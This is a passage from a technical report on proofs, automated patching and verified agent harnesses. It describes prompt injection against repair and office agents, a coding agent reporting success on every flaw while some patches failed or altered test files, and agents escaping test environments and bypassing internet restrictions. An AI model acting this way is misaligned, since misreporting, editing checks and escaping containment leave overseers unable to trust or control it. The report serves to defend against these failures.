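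Automation helps with part of this. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run again whenever Signal's developers change the code, and report an error if the change breaks an expected invariant. A person or agent then has to work out whether the code or the proof is at fault. Proofs about machine code are even more sensitive, because a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source stays the same. Agents could probably reuse much of the old proof, but DeepMind hasn't disclosed its costs, so the cost of verifying each new release of libsignal is unknown. *please measure verification burden* argues that researchers should measure these continuing costs separately from the initial cost. Without such figures, people may plan security measures around proofs they can't afford, or dismiss proofs that would have cost little.

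The kernel, though small, could also contain a bug that makes it accept a false proof. Lean has several independently written kernels, so a cautious user can check a proof with more than one and reject it if any of them does. This precaution matters more with AI authors than with human ones, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts to prove a false theorem is, in effect, searching the kernel for bugs.

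## Finding and patching software flaws automatically

Most software has no proof of correctness and is unlikely to get one soon, so people or automated tools must find and fix its flaws one at a time. Either way, each flaw goes through seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Source code, or a recent change to it | A suspected flaw | The tool misses the flaw or reports one that doesn't exist |
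| Reproduce | The suspected flaw | An input that triggers it | Nobody can build the right input |
| Locate | The triggering input and the crash report | The faulty lines of code | The program crashes far from the actual mistake |
| Write a patch | The faulty lines and the code around them | Changed code | The change hides the symptom |
| Validate | The patched program, the triggering input and the project's tests | A decision to keep or discard the patch | A wrong patch passes every check |
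| Review | The validated patch | A new release | Maintainers have no time, or reject it |
| Install | The new release | A patched system | Users put it off |

A fuzzer often handles the first two steps together. It runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps any that crash the program. Engineers usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it does something illegal, such as writing outside its allocated memory. Security researchers call an input that triggers a failure a "proof of vulnerability", but it demonstrates only that one failure and isn't a mathematical proof.

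It is hard to tell a real flaw from a convincing description of one without an input that triggers the flaw. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 only about 5% of submissions to curl's bug bounty were valid, and about 20% were fluent, machine-written reports with little substance. The project ended the bounty in January 2026. Reports have improved since then. *SoK*, a preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites curl's maintainer describing a high volume of good reports in October 2026.

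When a patch fails validation, the system gives the error messages to the model, which tries again. AI models write proofs in the same cycle, but a sound kernel rejects every faulty proof. The checks on a patch are much weaker, so some faulty patches get through.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could do everything up to validation without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the finalists' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from open-source C and Java projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on past ones, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training.

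DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The 68% is a share of all the flaws planted, although DARPA's text describes it as a share of those identified. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws found. No single system matched these combined totals.

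The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later analysed the organisers' database and counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. DARPA compares that with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look somewhat cheaper than they are, because a bounty pays for a confirmed flaw, whereas a task could end without one.

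Language models helped most where fuzzing is weak. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws, it found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the input that triggers a flaw often has to be something like a valid spreadsheet. Six finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. But the final scores are a poor measure of who had the best methods, because several systems broke down partway through. Building Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took about a terabyte of disk space and may have crashed two of them. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working.

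### Inside FuzzingBrain

The fourth-placed system, FuzzingBrain, came from a small team led from Texas A&M University. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. It ran on about 100 virtual machines.

A coordinating service first turns the project into many small test programs, each of which feeds inputs to one part of the code. Dropbear, a tool for logging in to remote machines, has 17 entry points for these tests, and using three sanitizers for each produces more than 50 test programs. The coordinator spreads these across the worker machines. A separate service analyses the source code to determine, for example, which functions an input can reach and by what route.

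Each worker runs an ordinary fuzzer alongside strategies in which a language model tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. If the model's input causes no crash, the worker saves it in a folder shared with the fuzzer, because such inputs are often nearly right and a small random change may make them work. The system deletes anything older than ten minutes to keep the folder from filling up.

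Once an input causes a crash, several patching strategies start in parallel. With the patch applied, the program must still compile, no known triggering input may still crash it, and the project's tests must still pass. The organisers then checked each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one team's input could still fail.

If FuzzingBrain has no triggering input after half the available time, it tries to write a patch anyway. This is riskier because the system can't check whether the patch stops an attack it has never reproduced, so it submits at most three such patches per task, compared with five per flaw when it has a triggering input.

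Zhang and colleagues found that only 23.3% of FuzzingBrain's patch submissions were correct. Most of the wrong ones came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because parallel strategies produced patches faster than the system could remove duplicates. Under the scoring rules, a team that got half its submissions on a task wrong lost only about 6% of its points for that task. Maintainers would be less forgiving, since they would have to read every patch.

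### Comparing four designs

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of organising the patching work on 19 Java flaws from the competition. Each system received the source code, the change that introduced the flaw, an input that triggers it and the project's tests. Several members of the FuzzingBrain team co-wrote the paper.

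In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps and calls the model only to write the patch. A single agent chooses each next step from a set of tools for searching, editing and testing. A multi-agent system divides the work among specialised agents, such as one that looks for the cause and another that reviews failed attempts. The fourth design was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which had not been adapted for patching.

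| Design | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow (FuzzingBrain) | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code did best but used far more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. There were only 19 flaws, so its lead of three could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the design and the number of attempts matter more than the model. The multi-agent results don't fit this conclusion well, because changing only the model lowered the score from 13 to 8.

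Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the full tests themselves, three of the patched programs either failed or contained altered test files. One of the failures was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a tool for coordinating servers. The agent made a change, decided it was sufficient and stopped before trying every triggering input. A multi-agent system fixed the same flaw. Separate software should therefore check every patch, using copies of the tests that the patching agent can't edit.

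In this comparison, a patch counted as successful if it stopped the known attack and passed the tests, though such a patch can still be wrong.

### Four kinds of evidence for a patch

Suppose the company's invoice software copies the reference on each invoice into a 32-byte space in memory. It also writes one byte to mark the end, so only references of up to 31 characters fit. The file format allows up to 65,535 characters, and the code doesn't check the length. A fuzzer crashes the program with a reference of 200 characters.

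A repair agent adds a line that rejects any reference exactly 200 characters long. The known attack now fails, and the project's tests pass because they use ordinary references of 8 to 20 characters. But references of 199 or 201 characters still overwrite memory, so an attacker can get around the patch by adding or removing one character.

More fuzzing would expose this patch almost at once, since nearly every length the format allows still causes an error. A better patch rejects anything longer than 32 characters but doesn't account for the extra byte, so a reference of exactly 32 characters writes 33 bytes. A fuzzer that tries 10,000 random lengths would miss that one with probability (1 − 1/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Real fuzzers would probably do better because they often deliberately try values near likely limits, but failing to find an error doesn't prove that there is none.

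A proof would have to show that n + 1 ≤ 32 for every length n that reaches the copying code. With the second patch, the attempt fails at n = 32, and the agent can use that case to correct the patch.

| Patch | Known attack fails | Tests pass | 10,000 random lengths find no error | Proof that the copy fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject exactly 200 characters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reject more than 32 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
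| Reject more than 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject every reference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last patch makes the software useless, and only the tests reveal this, so tests are still needed even with a proof that the flaw is gone.

A small change can also break a real patch. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) shows a fix that rejects any finished web address containing "." or "..", which stops attackers from reaching restricted folders. The flaw returns if one variable is changed so that the code checks the name of the field the user filled in instead of the finished address.

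Proof is still rare in this kind of work. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic report of proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash on inputs up to a certain size. They rate the evidence as weak because it comes from a single vendor.

### How often validated patches are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how many wrong patches get past the automatic checks. They ran two patching agents on the competition's planted flaws, kept the patches that compiled, stopped the known attack and passed the tests, and had two experts read each one. Of these patches, 20 of Claude Code's 53 were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent that only searched the code and wrote patches (46%).

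The two top-scoring finalists did better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. Another finalist, Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched also helped. People get fixes wrong too, and a study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes made before language models wrote patches failed to remove the flaw completely.

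Many of the wrong patches treated the symptom and not the cause. Agents often dealt with an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions. In Mongoose, a networking library, the crash reports named the original source files, but the program was built from a single file that combined them. The agents patched the original files, and the flaw stayed in the combined one. Other patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. One gave images the wrong colours along their edges. Another removed a line that released memory, which introduced a new flaw.

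The agents in this experiment used models from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, fixed 80%. Each model still left at least 16% unfixed. They also list a 1Password report from August 2026. According to its title, the patches that models write for complex new vulnerabilities are "often" flawed.

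A second model can review the patches. On another benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a model's verdict on a patch agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. Suppose 20% of patches are wrong and the reviewing model misjudges 15% of the good patches and 15% of the bad ones. It then accepts 71% of all patches (68% good and 3% bad), so about 4% of those it accepts are wrong. It also rejects good patches that make up 12% of the total. The real error rate among accepted patches would probably be higher than 4%, because the second model may well miss the same subtle mistakes as the first.

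### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind announced a repair agent called CodeMender in October 2025 and said that open-source projects had already accepted 72 of its security fixes. The company also says that CodeMender checks whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw and whether it breaks anything else, and forwards only patches that pass both checks. The 72 fixes are better evidence than a benchmark score because they went into real projects. But outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many patches maintainers rejected.

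In the same month, OpenAI announced Aardvark, which it calls an "agentic security researcher", and it followed this with a research preview of Codex Security in March 2026. According to Xu and colleagues, Aardvark and CodeMender combine language models with fuzzing, formal verification and symbolic execution, which works out what inputs would send a program down a given path. Both companies keep the details private, so outsiders can't tell which of these techniques produce the results.

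The lowest failure rate comes from a different OpenAI system, the Defense Factory, which finds and fixes flaws for selected partners. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that partners had rolled back 0.53% of its fixes. Lbath and colleagues treat this as expert-level patching. But partners roll back a fix only when somebody notices a problem. The patch that rejected references of exactly 200 characters would cause no problems for ordinary customers, so the company would have no reason to remove it until an attacker sent one with 201. The 0.53% figure is good evidence that the fixes rarely disrupt the partners' software, but much weaker evidence of how many flaws remain.

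### Slow maintainers and slow installation

Faster patch writing has so far done little to shorten the wait for a fix. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to software vendors. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. Chrome's median was shorter in 2026, at 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system as the finder.

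Whether maintainers fix a flaw seems to depend on how the report reaches them. Big Sleep, in the table below, is a Google agent that looks for flaws, and Patch the Planet is a programme run by the security company Trail of Bits.

| Source of reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, after the competition | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
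| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent without outside review | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The smaller, more selective programmes have much higher fix rates. Maintainers were about five times as likely to fix a flaw reported by Anthropic if an outside firm had reviewed the report. Lbath and colleagues warn that review may not explain the whole gap, because the programmes also differ in the software they cover and in the age and severity of the flaws. Sending a patch with the report may also help. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted.

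Users then have to install the fix. According to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025. In large companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Automatic updates help less than one might expect. In one study, silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual ones.

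Companies are right to be careful about skipping review, because many patches that pass validation are still wrong. They can automate more of the review where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and keep a person involved where a wrong patch could introduce a new vulnerability.

### Attacks on the repair agent

A repair agent reads bug reports, crash logs and source code, any of which strangers may have written. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, like the office assistant, but it can do more damage because its job is to change programs.

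Suppose an attacker finds a harmless crash in the company's payment software, in the code that checks each account number against the approved list. The attacker reports the crash and suggests fixing it by removing the check, which they call obsolete. If the agent does this, the crash stops, and the tests pass unless one of them tries to pay an unapproved account. The software can now pay unapproved accounts, which is a worse flaw than the crash, and the report contained no hidden instruction for a detector to find.

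Reproducing a flaw carries a more direct risk, because the agent has to run files that the reporter supplied. If the machine that runs them also stores the password for publishing new releases, an attacker could steal that password and send malicious code to every user.

The closest experimental evidence Lbath and colleagues cite concerns agents that watch for intrusions. Researchers misled the model in such an agent by planting text in the logs it reads. An attacker could plant text in crash logs in much the same way, though it is unknown how often an attack on a repair agent would succeed.

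Some precautions don't depend on recognising the attack. Each reproduction can run on a temporary machine that holds no passwords and has no internet access. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, describes a similar restriction in the competition, where systems could reach only approved language models and what they needed to build the software. Ordinary code can reject any patch that edits tests or release scripts. A reviewer can also judge the patch before reading the reporter's explanation for it.

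An agent that is good at finding flaws is harder to isolate, because it may find one in the system that confines it. In July 2026, without being told to, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. How to contain such agents is an open problem, according to Lbath and colleagues. Keeping passwords and publishing rights off the agent's machine limits what it can do if it gets out.

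## Proving the program that runs the model

Keeping passwords off an agent's machine limits the harm the agent can do, even if nobody can predict its behaviour. A proof about the harness, the program that runs the model, can do the same more generally because every tool call passes through the harness. But what the harness does depends on the model's outputs, and nobody has an accurate mathematical description of how the model produces them.

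Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, assume nothing about the model except that each request it makes is one the harness's interface allows. From this they prove that the harness produces only permitted effects, whatever the requests and their order.

### A model that can request anything

Moon and Varshney work in Dafny, where they declare the model as a procedure with no body. The verifier has no code to analyse, so the proof must hold for every value the procedure could return. It therefore applies whether the model behaves well, follows a hidden instruction or tries to get around the harness. It also applies to future models that use the same interface.

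Safety devices in other fields work on the same principle. When a nuclear reactor loses active control, gravity drops the control rods, whatever caused the failure. By contrast, a guarantee that relies on the model's good behaviour is only as strong as the evidence for that behaviour. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which deceptive behaviour planted in a model survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

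Repeated attempts don't help an attacker against a proof of this kind, because the theorem already covers every sequence of requests they could cause.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also leaves the language model unverified and instead verifies that the software running the model keeps it within bounds.

"Anything the interface allows" has to be a precisely defined set, which Moon and Varshney call the action type. For the office assistant, it could contain four kinds of action: read an email, look up a supplier, update a supplier's record, and pay a supplier. A payment action would consist of a supplier number and an amount. The harness doesn't act on text it can't parse into one of these four.

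### Rules about effects

Checking the actions alone isn't enough, because an action that looks harmless can do harm. After the hidden instruction changes the paper supplier's account number, the request to pay that supplier £4,200 looks exactly like a legitimate one. Only the message from the harness to the bank contains the attacker's account number.

Moon and Varshney therefore apply their rules to boundary events, the effects that cross from the harness to the outside world. In this example, the boundary event is "send £4,200 to this account". If the harness rejects a request, the boundary event has no effect.

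Suppose the company's owner wants the assistant to pay only accounts on an approved list and to send no more than £10,000 a day. The finance staff set the list each morning, and none of the assistant's tools can change it. A harness that meets both requirements would respond to a series of requests as follows.

| The model's request | What the harness sends to the bank | Total sent that day |
|---|---|---|
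| Pay the paper supplier £4,200 | £4,200 to the supplier's listed account | £4,200 |
| Change the paper supplier's account to the attacker's | Nothing | £4,200 |
| Pay the paper supplier another £4,200 | Nothing, because the account now in the record isn't on the list | £4,200 |
| Pay the cleaning company −£5,000 | Nothing, because the amount must be positive | £4,200 |
| Pay the cleaning company £5,800 | £5,800 to the company's listed account | £10,000 |
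| Pay the cleaning company £1 | Nothing, because the payment would exceed the limit | £10,000 |

The list must be separate from the supplier records. Otherwise, the attacker's account would pass the check as soon as the model updated the record, and the company would lose its money even though the theorem that payments go only to accounts on the list was still true.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the negative payment, because a model would rarely request one. But if the harness added the amount to the running total without checking it, the total would fall to −£800, and the model could then send another £10,800. The proof has to cover negative amounts because the action type allows any whole number, so it fails until a programmer adds the check.

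These rules don't stop the assistant from paying the cleaning firm £5,800 it isn't owed, but they limit the loss to £10,000 a day, all of it paid to businesses the company knows and can ask for a refund.

Rejecting a request can also leave useful work undone. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that sits between the model and its tools. When the model makes a forbidden call, the checker searches for a similar call that the rules allow and returns it with a machine-checked proof that it complies. The proof doesn't show that the user would want the new call, so a person might still need to confirm a changed payment, for example.

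### Two state machines and a theorem

To prove that a harness follows its rules, Moon and Varshney describe it twice, each time as a state machine. A state machine has a set of states, including a starting state, and possible steps between them. The notation s —a/e→ s′ means that when the model requests action a in state s, the machine may emit event e and move to state s′. Each machine must have at least one possible step for every action in every state, so no request can leave it stuck.

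The abstract machine is as simple as possible. For the office assistant, its state is a single number t, the total sent so far today, which starts at zero. If the model requests a payment, the machine may either do nothing or send a positive amount x to an account on the list and add x to t. It may send x only if t + x ≤ 10,000. No other request moves money. This machine is easy to prove safe by induction. The total starts below the limit, and the only step that changes it keeps it within the limit, so it never exceeds £10,000.

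The concrete machine describes how the harness works. It might store the supplier records and a list of the day's payments in pence, and add up that list whenever it needs the total. A direct proof about it would have to deal with all these details at once. Moon and Varshney instead prove that everything the concrete machine does corresponds to something the abstract machine could have done. This relationship is called refinement, and the seL4 proof has the same structure.

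Refinement needs a way to match the two machines. Let R be the set of pairs (m, c) in which the abstract state m and the concrete state c represent the same situation. Here, that means t equals the sum of the stored payments. Let Q be the set of matching event pairs, such as sending £4,200 and sending 420,000 pence to the same account. Finally, let P be the safety rule for steps of the abstract machine and Π the safety rule for steps of the concrete one. The concrete machine refines the abstract machine if it meets three conditions:

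1. **Start.** The starting states match: (m₀, c₀) ∈ R.
2. **Step.** If (m, c) ∈ R and the concrete machine can take the step c —a/e→ c′, then the abstract machine can take some step m —a/f→ m′ with (m′, c′) ∈ R and (f, e) ∈ Q.
3. **Safety.** For every such pair of steps, P(m, a, f, m′) ⇒ Π(c, a, e, c′).

The theorem has two premises. One is that P holds at every step of the abstract machine for every possible sequence of actions, and the other is that the concrete machine refines the abstract one. It concludes that every run of the concrete machine, with any model choosing the actions, satisfies

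Π(cᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, cᵢ₊₁) for all i ≥ 0.

If the simple description is safe whatever the model requests, and the detailed description allows only behaviour that the simple one allows, then the detailed description is safe too.

The proof takes an arbitrary run of the concrete machine and builds a matching run of the abstract one. The starting states match. For the first concrete step, the step condition supplies an abstract step with the same action, and the two machines end in matching states, so the condition applies again to the next step. Repeating this gives an abstract run with the same sequence of actions. P holds at every step of that run, so by the safety condition Π holds at every step of the concrete run. The argument doesn't depend on why the model chose those actions. It also covers a model that chooses at random, because each random outcome is another sequence of actions.

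Programming mistakes usually show up as failures of the step condition. Suppose the harness sends each payment to the bank and adds it to the stored list only when the bank replies. If the reply never arrives, £4,200 has gone out but the stored total hasn't changed. The abstract machine's total rises whenever it sends money, so it has no matching step and Dafny can't complete the proof. In the real system, a model that kept retrying after lost replies could send £4,200 repeatedly without reaching the limit. The programmer can fix this by recording each payment before sending it. A failed payment then uses up part of the day's limit, which is inconvenient but safe.

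### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source harness of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does a piece of work, such as calling the model or reading a file. When a node finishes, it emits an action, and the harness follows the connection with the matching label to the next node. Moon and Varshney believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

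The interface they verified has four types of action, and the proof enforces three rules:

- The agent can read files only inside a chosen folder.
- It can call only tools on an approved list.
- It can take no more than a fixed number of steps.

Language models did most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications, state machines and proofs, which Dafny then checked. The safety rules were normally written without access to PocketFlow's code, so that they couldn't just restate what the code already did.

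The researchers ran this process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that finds documents to help answer questions. For comparison, they lifted the restriction on seeing the code in some runs. Dafny accepted every final proof, although in one case a rule had become empty and restricted nothing. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflow, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. The checking times suggest that developers could recheck an existing proof whenever they change the code. They would pay for more tokens only when a change breaks the proof.

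It is much less clear how the effort of proof would grow for a larger harness. Each new type of action adds cases to the proof, and Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be interfaces with dozens of action types. They name LangChain, a widely used agent framework, as a possible next target.

The three rules are also weak. The second restricts which tools the agent calls, but not what it does with them. An office assistant needs its payment tool on the approved list, and the rule would then let it pay anyone. The method can handle rules about accounts and amounts, but someone has to write and prove them.

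The file rule has a subtler weakness. The formal version in the paper's appendix requires each path to start with the name of the chosen folder. The path "/invoices/../payroll" starts with "/invoices", but on most systems ".." means going up one level, so the path leads to the payroll folder. Unless other code rewrites paths into a standard form before the check, the theorem could be true while the agent reads files outside the folder.

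### From the state machine to the running program

The theorem covers the concrete state machine, which is a mathematical description and not the program that runs. Moon and Varshney close part of this gap by writing an executable version in Dafny, proving that it matches the state machine, and using Dafny's compiler to translate it into Python. When they tested the resulting program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. But they have no proof that the compiler translates correctly, so it is part of the trusted base. The proof also carries over only to this translated program, so a company that runs the original PocketFlow code has to trust that the language models described it accurately.

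The trusted base also includes the code that turns the model's text into actions. Moon and Varshney rely on this code only to produce valid members of the action type, but how much checking that requires depends on the type. If the type allows any integer as a payment, the verified code has to reject negative amounts. A type that allows only positive amounts makes the proof easier, but it moves that check into the unverified parser.

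The state machine leaves out some features of real programs, including timing, hardware faults and concurrency (several operations running at once). Suppose the assistant has sent £4,200, and two requests to pay £5,800 arrive together. If the harness checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to exactly £10,000, so it sends both and the total reaches £15,800. This can't happen in the state machine, which finishes one step before starting the next.

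*Stop Means Stop* (2026) addresses this problem for a small piece of Rust code that decides which of an agent's effects may go ahead. A lock makes the code take one decision at a time. The main proofs are about a model that follows the Rust line by line, and tests compare the model with the code. A separate tool then checks the real concurrent code under a limited number of timings. This work found two defects that ordinary testing had missed.

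Another way to reduce the gap is to run the same functions that appear in the proof. *Agenra* (2026) does this with a checker written in Lean. Python code sends each tool call to the checker, which deducts the call from the agent's quota before the tool runs. This is also the safe order in the payment example. The Python code and the outside tools remain in the trusted base. Human reviewers do too, because the checker can confirm that someone approved an action but not that the approval was right.

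People who rely on a proof should ask for a list of its assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a study of language models writing proofs for Rust code, found that code could pass as verified even though it depended on functions nobody had verified.

### When the interface is too wide

Even a perfect proof gives little protection if the interface lets the agent do almost anything. The usual example is a shell, a program that runs any command typed into it. Many agents have one so that developers don't have to write a separate tool for every job. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, passes each of the model's commands directly to the operating system.

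If the office assistant had a shell, its boundary event would be "run this command", and the command could run a program that contacts the bank. Moon and Varshney say the guarantee then "collapses" onto the shell. The harness could still obey a proven rule that the agent uses only approved tools, including the shell, but the owner could no longer learn anything about payments from that proof.

Allowing an agent to run only certain commands protects less than it seems to. A coding agent needs to run a project's tests, which are programs, so an agent that can edit them can run any code. Installing a software package can also run a stranger's code. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of attacks by the company's own security testers, warns that commands like these amount to unlimited access when an attacker can influence the agent. A tool that only writes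 files can give the same access if another program later runs one of them. NVIDIA advises avoiding command-line tools wherever possible and letting agents write only to places from which nothing runs.

An invoice assistant can probably follow this advice because it does a few well-defined jobs, but the advice is much harder to apply to general-purpose agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that these agents combine tools as they go, visit arbitrary web addresses and can take any number of steps, so there is no fixed list of actions to write rules about.

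More tools also require more rules, and the combined effect of those rules can be hard to see. *Tether* (2026) uses a policy of 24 rules, plus many lists of permitted items and exceptions. Its developers state the few properties that matter most, such as that secret data never reaches the agent. They then use a language model to write Lean proofs that the full policy guarantees these properties for action sequences of any length. The proofs make a long policy easier to trust, but they can't make a shell safe if the policy allows the agent to use it without restriction.

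The choice of interface therefore matters more than the proof technique. A tool that can only pay a supplier's listed account is less flexible than a shell, but it makes it possible to prove a useful theorem about payments. For a coding agent that needs a shell, most of the protection must come from limiting what the shell can reach.

### Effects that bypass the interface

Like a runtime monitor, the theorem depends on effect exclusivity. If every real effect corresponds to an event in the concrete machine, then every real effect obeys the rules. But the theorem doesn't cover effects that bypass the harness's interface, so if the assistant can reach the bank by another route, it could break the £10,000 limit even though the theorem holds.

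A programmer can easily leave such routes open by accident, for example by adding a reporting tool that connects directly to the internet or storing the bank password in a file that another tool can read. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions that the company's safety case had relied on to keep it off the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

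Controlling which programs have the credentials can make the assumption more likely to hold. If only the verified payment code has the bank password, other software can connect to the bank but can't make a payment in the company's name. *Proof of Execution* (2026) recommends a practice of this kind, which it calls "effector-exclusive credentialing". It proves that the practice is enough to justify another assumption that checkers often need, that the record of an agent's actions is complete.

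A second barrier is a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or similar software limits what a program can do, such as which files it can open and which machines it can contact. The company could run the assistant's document-reading tools in a sandbox with no network access, so that if a malicious invoice took control of one, the tool still couldn't contact the bank.

Engineers usually test and inspect sandboxes rather than prove them correct, and sandboxes rely on large operating systems that contain undiscovered flaws. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that could give an attacker greater privileges and went unnoticed for nearly ten years. A verified kernel such as seL4 could reduce this risk, but most agent software runs on ordinary operating systems. Moon and Varshney recommend using both a sandbox and a verified harness, because a sandbox can limit the damage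 from a faulty harness, while a verified harness can block a forbidden payment that a sandbox would let through. The sandbox has to allow some connection to the bank, and it generally can't tell a forbidden payment from a permitted one.

The principle of least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, covers some of what remains. If the bank can limit a password to £10,000 a day and a fixed list of accounts, someone who steals it can't exceed those limits. This is simpler than a proof about the harness, and it still works if the harness fails. But it depends on what the bank offers, and many outside services offer only broad permissions.

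NVIDIA's testers found that strict network limits made their attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers had to work through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly. They could still often get passwords by persuading the agent to reveal them in its chat replies. A reply is also an effect on the outside world, and a harness can't usefully block all replies. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping permanent passwords where the agent can't reach them. If a task needs a credential, the agent should get a temporary one with narrow permissions that is cancelled when the task is done.

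## Checking the order of tool calls against rules

Moon and Varshney's rules for PocketFlow restrict single calls or count steps, but many company rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a person must approve an invoice before the assistant pays it, and a customer-service agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening their order. Each call in a forbidden sequence can look normal by itself, so a monitor needs a record of the agent's past calls and a precise language for describing their order.

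### From a sentence to a state machine

Temporal logic can express rules about the order of tool calls by adding operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The versions used for agents work on finite records, because an agent's session ends. Three operators are enough for the invoice example.

| Operator | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at that step and at every later step in the record |
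| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at that step or at some later step in the record |
| O φ ("once") | φ held at that step or at some earlier step |

The rule "no payment before approval" becomes

G(pay → O approve).

At every step, if the call is a payment, an approval must already have happened. A record obeys the rule if the formula is true at the record's first step. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses only operators that look forward, so the rule in its language would be (¬pay) W approve, meaning that no payment happens until there is an approval, and none happens at all if no approval comes. Both formulas are true of exactly the same records.

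A program can check this rule with a machine that has three states and starts in Waiting.

| Current state | After an approval | After a payment | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the assistant reads the paper supplier's email, looks up the supplier, gets a manager's approval and pays. The machine stays in Waiting until the manager approves, then moves to Approved and stays there, so the sequence is permitted. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction instead, it reads the email, updates the supplier's account number and tries to pay. The machine is still in Waiting at that point, so the payment moves it to Violated. A monitor that blocks calls checks for this move before the payment runs, refuses the call and leaves the machine in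 Waiting.

The approval has to come from outside the model, for instance from a button that only the manager can press. If the model could record an approval itself, the hidden instruction could tell it to do so.

### One approval for one invoice

This machine has an obvious hole. If the manager approves a £300 cleaning invoice, the machine moves to Approved and lets through every later payment, including £4,200 to the attacker. The approval has to apply to a particular invoice i:

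G ∀i (pay(i) → O approve(i)).

Three states are no longer enough, because the monitor has to record which invoices have approval. With ten invoices there are 1,024 possible sets of approved invoices, and each set needs its own state. If the number of invoices has no limit, no fixed number of states is enough. In practice, the monitor keeps a list of approved invoices and searches it before each payment.

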